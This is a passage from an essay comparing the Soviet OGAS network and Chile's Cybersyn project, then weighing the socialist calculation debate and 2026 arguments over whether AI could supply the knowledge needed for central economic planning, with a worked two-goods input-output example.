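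Beer's plan decentralised decisions more than Glushkov's did. A factory had the first chance to solve its own problem, and its management helped to set the time limit for doing so. Glushkov said little about what a factory could decide for itself. Beer claimed his scheme gave "maximum decentralization" consistent with holding the whole together. Critics reply that it was still a hierarchy, and *Beer's ideas* counts four levels of control from the firm to the total economy. Peters' phrase for the Soviet designs, "decentralized pyramids", would describe Beer's nested levels equally well.

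In practice, the factories seem to have lost the head start that Beer's design gave them. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programming team, told Medina that his office ran the figures through the computer each afternoon and sent the results to CORFO. It did not notify the factories' government-appointed managers or follow Beer's sequence of timed warnings. If he remembered correctly, the design's main safeguard for local autonomy was not used in daily operation.

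In both projects, the country's leaders set the goals of the economy. When Beer drew System 5 for the nation, the place he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people). But a president who identifies himself with the people still makes the decision. Allende also said that companies "will have to conform to the Government's planning". The important difference is that Chile had free elections and an opposition in Congress, so voters could change the goals. They had this power because of Chile's constitution, and Beer's system would have worked without it. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa saw this and invited him to build similar systems in 1973.

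Beer wanted workers to model their own factories because they knew them best. Medina found that engineers often talked down to workers or dealt only with managers, and that most workers never heard of Cybersyn. *Cybernetics and planned economies* (2018) quotes a *New Yorker* article in which one engineer called the modelling "fairly technocratic" and "top down". Exceptions included the appliance maker MADEMSA, where employees used the figures as a basis for bonuses, but the work stopped when the manager who supported it left. Training programmes had barely begun when the coup came, so a longer trial might have gone better, though more time or equipment would not obviously have cured the engineers' condescension.

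### A body with a brain

Peters groups Glushkov with Beer and contrasts them both with Baran, the packet-switching pioneer. In a passage quoted in Kaslov's *That was unexpected*, a reader's review of *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters writes that Baran imagined a network like "a brain without a body", whereas Glushkov and Beer imagined a nation like "a body with a brain". Baran was designing communications that could survive damage, and his network did not depend on what the messages were about. Glushkov and Beer wanted networks attached to factories, so that information would lead to action. Mamali similarly describes OGAS as the nation's nervous system, serving "a single incorporated body of workers".

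Peters says he is oversimplifying, but the grouping is useful because it explains why calling either project an early internet is misleading. Furtherfield makes this point about Cybersyn in a review of Peters' book, since its data would probably have been open only to a select few. But the comparison hides a difference in how Beer and Glushkov thought a body should be run. Beer modelled his system on how the nervous system keeps the heart and lungs going without conscious thought, so that the brain is alerted to an organ only when something is wrong. Glushkov wanted a brain that could consult the records of any organ at any time.

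Peters also explains the body with a brain as "a government in touch with its people". That phrase fits Beer's side project Cyberfolk better than Cybersyn. Beer proposed giving a sample of households meters to signal pleasure or displeasure while politicians spoke on television. The team never put it into operation.

### Buckermann on the "government of persons"

The sociologist Paul Buckermann also compares the projects, starting from Friedrich Engels' prediction that under socialism the "administration of things" would replace the "government of persons". He argues that both OGAS and Cybersyn were meant partly to bring this about, by having an information system take over work from fallible and corruptible politicians. Officials in both countries then took the parts they liked, such as computers or telex lines, and dropped the wider reform. The new tools made the state stronger instead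 of causing it to wither away.

Beer rejected the charge of technocracy. He blamed it on popular accounts that described only the technology, and wrote that every discussion he could recall in his core group was about the needs of the people. He thought management science "should not develop its own ideology; but it should attest to one", which is why the project had a political director, Flores, as well as a scientific one. *Transitional programme*, a sympathetic review of Medina's 2011 book, likewise presents Cybersyn as a "political technology" for democratic socialist planning. Espejo (2022), in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*, still describes the project's purpose as helping Chile to leave its bureaucratic history behind.

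Espejo's letters from the time support Buckermann's argument more strongly. In May 1973 he told Beer that ideological problems came second in the short term, and that the team could "dismantle the bureaucracy" by modelling practical economic problems. A colleague, Tomás Kohn, had warned Beer a month earlier that managers accepted the work only as "tools to achieve a more effective traditional management". Beer feared the same thing, and wrote that spring that the pieces of his invention could become "instruments of oppression" if people dismantled it and used them separately.

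Buckermann is right about the dismantling, and Beer largely agreed with him, but Buckermann overstates how much politics the designers meant to replace. Cybersyn kept a president at the top and OGAS kept the Party, so both were meant to replace paperwork and middle officials more than rulers. The two projects were also dismantled for different reasons. Soviet ministries were protecting themselves from their rivals, while in Chile Flores, the project's founder, pulled the telex network out of the project to keep an elected government in power.

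### Why neither case tests computerised planning

OGAS cannot show whether a computer network could have run the Soviet economy, because nobody connected the network. Cybersyn did run in part, but it was a monitoring system that flagged unusual figures. It did not work out which factory should get which materials or what the country should produce. It covered a minority of firms in one sector for less than two years, while the United States was cutting off credit and inflation was soaring. Even a finished Cybersyn would have left out much of the economy. After the October strike, Beer concluded that he had modelled state-owned industry and neglected distribution, which the opposition had attacked. He drew up a larger scheme that included shops and neighbourhood supply councils, but the government did not reorganise itself to match it.

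The coup does not show how well the software worked either, since a working simulator would not have stopped it. Cybersyn did have trouble getting people to supply data, a problem that any larger system would share. The factories had to send only a few numbers a day, but Benadof recalled that reminding their managers to do it was one of the team's great frustrations.

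## Glushkov in arguments about planning by algorithm and AI

Writers still cite OGAS and Cybersyn when they argue about whether a computer could plan a whole economy today. They often treat three different claims as one: that OGAS could have worked, that today's computers can calculate a plan, and that AI can supply the knowledge a plan needs. A fast enough computer might have solved all of Glushkov's equations while the ministries still refused to share their records. Even if AI can gather better data than any Soviet statistician could, that does not show that OGAS was workable in 1970.

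### The socialist calculation debate

The socialist calculation debate, over whether an economy can allocate resources rationally without market prices, began in the 1920s. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, trace it to the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. He argued that if the state owns all the machines and materials, nobody trades them, so they have no real prices. A planner then cannot tell whether a bridge would be cheaper in steel or in concrete. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising them for goods in shortage and lowering them for goods in surplus until supply matched demand.

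Friedrich Hayek answered them in 1945 with what economists now call the knowledge problem. The information a planner needs is scattered, local, changing and often unspoken. A shipper knows which lorry is coming back half empty this afternoon, and a shopkeeper knows which customers will accept a substitute. In a market these people act on what they know, and everyone else sees only a change in price. Hayek complained that economists who start with all the data in one place assume that the problem is already solved.

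Lange returned to the subject late in life, after computers had arrived. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes him calling the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and predicting that a machine would solve its equations in under half a second. But solving the equations faster does not answer Hayek's earlier question of where their numbers would come from.

### Was OGAS a reform of planning?

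Pikhorovich (2022), in *Glushkov and His Ideas*, disputes the description of OGAS as a "Soviet internet". He argues that the internet became a means of communication, whereas Glushkov wanted a network that would automate the management of the economy, and that nobody has built such a network.

Pikhorovich draws on a book-length interview from the 1970s in which Glushkov set out a theory of history to go with the network. Glushkov thought humanity had met two "information barriers", points at which an economy became too complicated for the existing ways of managing it. People overcame the first, when clan economies broke up, by inventing money and hierarchies of command. The second began to appear in the 1930s, and neither money nor hierarchy was enough to overcome it. Glushkov thought computers would let people take in the whole economy "at a single glance", as they could when it was no bigger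 than a household.

On this account, the Soviet leadership had to choose in the mid-1960s between planning with computers and letting the market regulate production. It chose the market, through the 1965 reform associated with Kosygin and the economist Yevsei Liberman. Glushkov recalled bitterly that the reform's supporters had promised Kosygin it would cost no more than the paper for the decree.

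Objections from a critic at the time support Pikhorovich's account of the purpose of Glushkov's plan. Lugachyov (2021), in *Once Again on Scientific and Technological Progress and the Advantages of Socialism*, quotes M. Bor, an official of the Central Statistical Department. Bor objected that Glushkov's commission was implying that Soviet planning had been unscientific for years and needed replacing. His department proposed keeping the existing system and adding powerful machines to compare more variants of each plan. Bor had no reason to flatter Glushkov, and he plainly thought he was opposing a reform.

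The claim that the Soviet Union chose market reform over Glushkov's network is less convincing. The 1965 reform judged enterprises by their sales and profits, but the state still set prices and Gosplan still planned the economy. Renato Flores, who translated Pikhorovich's essay, describes the reform more accurately as introducing "some market mechanisms". The statisticians were also fighting Glushkov for control of the network, and they would have had the same reasons to fight him without Liberman.

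Pikhorovich's best evidence that OGAS could have worked comes from one factory, a television plant in Lviv that installed an automated management system from Glushkov's institute in 1967. He reports that production rose by 7 per cent and stocks fell by 20 per cent, but he gives no comparison with similar plants. Even if the system caused the whole improvement, OGAS would have needed honest figures from rival organisations, which a factory does not need to manage its own stockroom.

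Lugachyov, an economist at Moscow State University, has a more practical use for the story. He wants the managers of Russia's national "Digital Economy" programme to learn from Soviet mistakes, above all from the decision of December 1967 that led the country to copy IBM's System/360 computers. Glushkov and other designers objected. Lugachyov believes the decision wrecked the civilian computer industry and left Russia dependent on Western technology. (He also says that the earlier Soviet machines came in incompatible families and could not have formed a national network, so the country did need some common standard.)

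But Lugachyov follows Mises in holding that no technology, including better computers, could have saved a planned economy that lacked private ownership and real prices. Kitova and Kitov are much warmer about the Soviet network projects, which they credit with helping Russia's later digital economy. Someone could use either view to justify spending on Russian computing today without believing that OGAS would have worked.

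### A plan for two goods

Imagine an economy that makes only steel and machines. Each unit of steel uses up 0.2 units of steel and 0.1 of a machine. Each machine uses up 0.3 units of steel and 0.4 of a machine. After production has taken its share, the population wants 65 units of steel and 20 machines. Planners write this as x = Ax + d, where x is total output, A is the table of input requirements and d is final demand:

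steel = 0.2 × steel + 0.3 × machines + 65

machines = 0.1 × steel + 0.4 × machines + 20

The solution is 100 units of steel and 50 machines. Production uses 35 units of the steel and 30 of the machines, which leaves the 65 units of steel and 20 machines that people wanted.

Now suppose the managers of the machine works report needing 0.4 units of steel per machine instead of 0.3, because a secret reserve would protect them against late deliveries. The computer then returns a plan for about 106.8 units of steel and 51.1 machines. The arithmetic is correct, but the plan is wrong because the reported figure is false. About 5.1 units of the extra steel pile up in the machine works' stores. The other 1.7 units, along with the 1.1 extra machines, are used up making a surplus that nobody needs.

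Calculation is no longer much of an obstacle to planning an economy. Pikhorovich reports Glushkov's estimate that managing the Soviet economy in the mid-1970s required about 10^16 mathematical operations a year. A person without a machine could perform a million a year, so the job would have needed 10 billion people. A laptop that performs a hundred billion operations a second would finish it in a little over a day. Glushkov's estimate was rough, and a more detailed plan would take longer, but modern computers could handle far more operations than he estimated.

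The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell had already made calculation central to their case for planning in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). Most products use only a few others directly, so most entries in a realistic input-output table are zeros, and a computer can reach a good answer by repeated approximation. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski pointed instead to companies such as Walmart, which plan internally on a huge scale. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite them and the critic Evgeny Morozov among writers who see the makings of socialism in capitalist corporations. Walmart does show that a large organisation can plan its supplies by computer, but it also has outside suppliers who quote prices and rivals who take its customers when it plans badly.

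In *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*, published in New Left Review, Morozov suspects that the defenders of capitalism, too, are looking for a more attractive way to justify their system, having had little good publicity since the financial crisis.

### Can AI supply the knowledge?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig start from Hayek's problem rather than Glushkov's network, and they make the most careful case that AI weakens that problem. They model a headquarters and two local managers, such as the central office of a café chain and the managers of two of its cafés. In the model, whoever owns the ovens and premises has more reason to put effort into using them well.

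Whether central ownership is better depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. The second, α, is the share of that value a manager could still obtain alone. Central ownership is certain to be better when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If a manager could obtain a fifth of the value alone, this threshold is 1.6.

That result assumes that headquarters can use what the managers know. If a manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood can't be transferred, the model implies that the café is better left in the manager's hands, as Hayek would have expected. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI makes such knowledge transferable, because it can digitise old records, learn skills from recordings of experts at work, and find patterns in sales data that no shopkeeper had noticed. The argument for coordination then applies, and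 they predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

This theory is about firms, though, and does not imply that one headquarters could run everything. A café chain buys its coffee at a market price and can go bankrupt, and neither would be true of a planner who owned the whole economy.

The Cosmos Institute essay opens and closes with Glushkov as a warning. It attributes the rejection of OGAS to its cost, which is too simple, since the ministries went on to spend heavily on their own computers. The essay is better on theory. Sony's surveys before the Walkman's launch in 1979 found no demand for a tape player that could not record, and people wanted one only after they had seen it. For such a product, the planner in the two-goods example would have had no figure to enter for final demand, even if everyone had reported honestly.

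The same essay also makes a weaker argument from tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to explain it. A bank manager may sense from a borrower's manner that something is wrong, and the essay expresses doubt that a machine could ever do the same. It acknowledges, however, that the philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that theory could not replace, and that cars now drive themselves. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* draws on research into the inner workings of language models to argue that enthusiasts have misjudged what kind of knowledge the models' abilities represent. Robson and Tosi, writing for the University at Buffalo, suggest that AI will always lack the right information at the right time. "Always" is hard to defend for a technology that keeps acquiring skills people had thought unteachable.

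It is easier to check what a factory does than what it could do. The false steel figure is a lie about something physical, so cameras, scales and delivery records could expose it. Glushkov's plan to collect data where it arose was a sensible start on that problem, and AI could go much further. A manager's claim that the works cannot produce more than 50 machines is harder to check, because nobody can measure output that has never happened. Carl Benedikt Frey made a similar distinction for the IMF (2025), writing that Soviet planners could manage standardised operations but struggled when technology was uncertain, because they had no benchmarks for judging a factory's performance.

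### Sandbu, Pirrong and the Chinese economists

In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, a *Financial Times* columnist, argued that AI might bring about the planned economy that socialists dreamt of in the twentieth century. INDEP, an international network of researchers and activists who favour democratic planning, quotes him in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) as calling that economy "never remotely realistic — until now". Sandbu starts from the calculation debate, not from OGAS. He suggests that AI could go beyond collecting prices and predict, better than prices can, who wants or can produce what, and at what cost.

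The finance professor Craig Pirrong replied in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a post on his blog Streetwise Professor. He compares AI with the Soviet planning agency Gosplan, granting that AI has far more information but saying it is still a sliver of what people use when they make decisions. Machines break, workers find better ways to use them, and employees know a great deal that they do not tell their employers. Pirrong doubts that AI would find it easy to get this information when firms struggle to get it from their own staff. He adds that Sandbu's AI would learn from the prices of millions of transactions, but that those transactions would stop once AI allocated the goods.

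Sandbu's side has a good answer to part of this. A planned economy could still sell bread and shoes in shops, let their prices move and record what people bought. It also does not need to know everything, only enough to do better than markets, which make expensive mistakes too. But if the state owned all the blast furnaces, it could not find a price for them this way, because nobody would be bidding against anyone else. This was Mises' original objection, and better predictions of what shoppers want do not remove it.

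Pirrong also describes a case that supports both sides. American electricity grid operators collect offers to supply power and bids to buy it for each location, sometimes for every five minutes. A program then works out which power stations should run. He says this closely resembles what Lange and Lerner had in mind. A central computer can evidently allocate a complicated product very quickly, but the program depends on offers from companies that know their own costs and have money at stake.

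APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a Dutch pension investor's reply to Sandbu, uses Chile as its historical example and the iPhone as its example of a new product. It concedes that AI could run experiments too, but asks who would decide which ideas to test and which failures deserve another chance. In a market, millions of people make those decisions separately, and a rejected inventor can try another investor. Sandbu would need a planned economy in which someone could still back an idea after the planner had rejected it.

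The sociologist Olessia Kirtchik raises another objection. INDEP's *Article By Olessia Kirtchik On Algorithmic Prediction And Economic Planning* (2026) summarises her view that AI projects from past data without looking for the underlying mechanisms. She asks whether a model built on market data from before 2008 could have predicted the financial crisis. This is a fair challenge to Sandbu, but it is also a difficulty for Hayek's followers, since investors mostly failed to foresee the crisis even though they could see market prices.

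*The Economist* reported that summer that Chinese economists were taking AI planning seriously. Vesti's *ИИ-коммунизм* ("AI communism"), published in Russia on 13 August 2026, relays the report through the business outlet RBC. In this third-hand version, economists with links to state planning say that advanced AI could match supply with demand and bring unprecedented prosperity. The article names none of these economists and describes no working system, so it is evidence of little more than interest in the idea. Robson and Tosi name one Chinese advocate, the legal scholar Feng Xiang, who has presented AI as an alternative to market signals.

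Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, describes a different Chinese argument, about who will control the gains from AI, in Pearls and Irritations' *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*. If China's new capitalists use the country's savings, which he estimates at about $25 trillion, to buy up assets, he expects the economy to fall into a "rent trap". If they invest the money abroad, he expects China to live off poorer countries as the West did. A government could face either problem whether or not it used AI to plan production.

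### Data, goals and control

Almost all of these writers discuss using AI to carry out public business such as planning. Making rules for AI systems and the companies that build them is a separate subject.

The most useful lesson of OGAS for governing with AI is that people have reasons to withhold data, and better software does not remove those reasons. Lugachyov observes that Glushkov's electronic money would have made transactions visible, which some important participants may not have wanted. He thinks a similar problem still prevents electronic auctions from working fully in Russia, although the technology for them exists.

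Somebody also has to set the goals. Vesti attributes the pyramids of tinned seaweed in Soviet shops to a five-year plan for 1981–1985 that ordered mass production of a cheap food few people wanted. Better demand forecasts might have prevented that mistake, but they cannot determine how much a country should spend on hospitals instead of tanks. In the two-goods example, the planners have to choose final demand before the computer can start.

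The economist Aaron Benanav would have investment boards bring values other than efficiency into decisions about production. The Ideas Letter's *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* objects that people also discover new values through their work, and that his scheme gives them no way to bring those values to the boards. An earlier Ideas Letter essay, *Socialism After AI*, criticizes socialists for treating technology as neutral equipment to install in better institutions. Glushkov's network was not neutral in that sense. According to Pikhorovich, he believed that computers could manage an economy effectively only as a single complex, without competition or trade secrets.

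Agencies may still be unwilling to share control, as Peters' account of the feuding ministries suggests, and AI could make their rivalry worse. Acemoglu (2023) discusses the hope that "AI socialism" could outperform markets, but Vesti reports that he has since warned that large language models tend to concentrate data. An agency that held the data and the model would have even more to lose by sharing them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power, so a government that overcame the rivalry might create a different danger.

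Very little of this literature concerns governing AI. In one exception, the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek in July 2026 to argue that gathering everyone's knowledge for "a centralized intelligence" has the same problem as central planning. The economist Donald Boudreaux, who blogs as DBx (2026), quoted the company with approval and added that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. The company's argument concerns how many AI systems there should be and who should shape them, and it draws on Hayek rather than Glushkov's experience. APG likewise argues that governments should stop a single AI company from dominating the field.

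OGAS is only loosely analogous to the regulation of AI companies. A regulator, like Glushkov, would need information from organisations that may prefer to keep it to themselves. But Glushkov wanted the ministries' data to coordinate what they produced, whereas a regulator could inspect a company's models and forbid certain uses without running the company.
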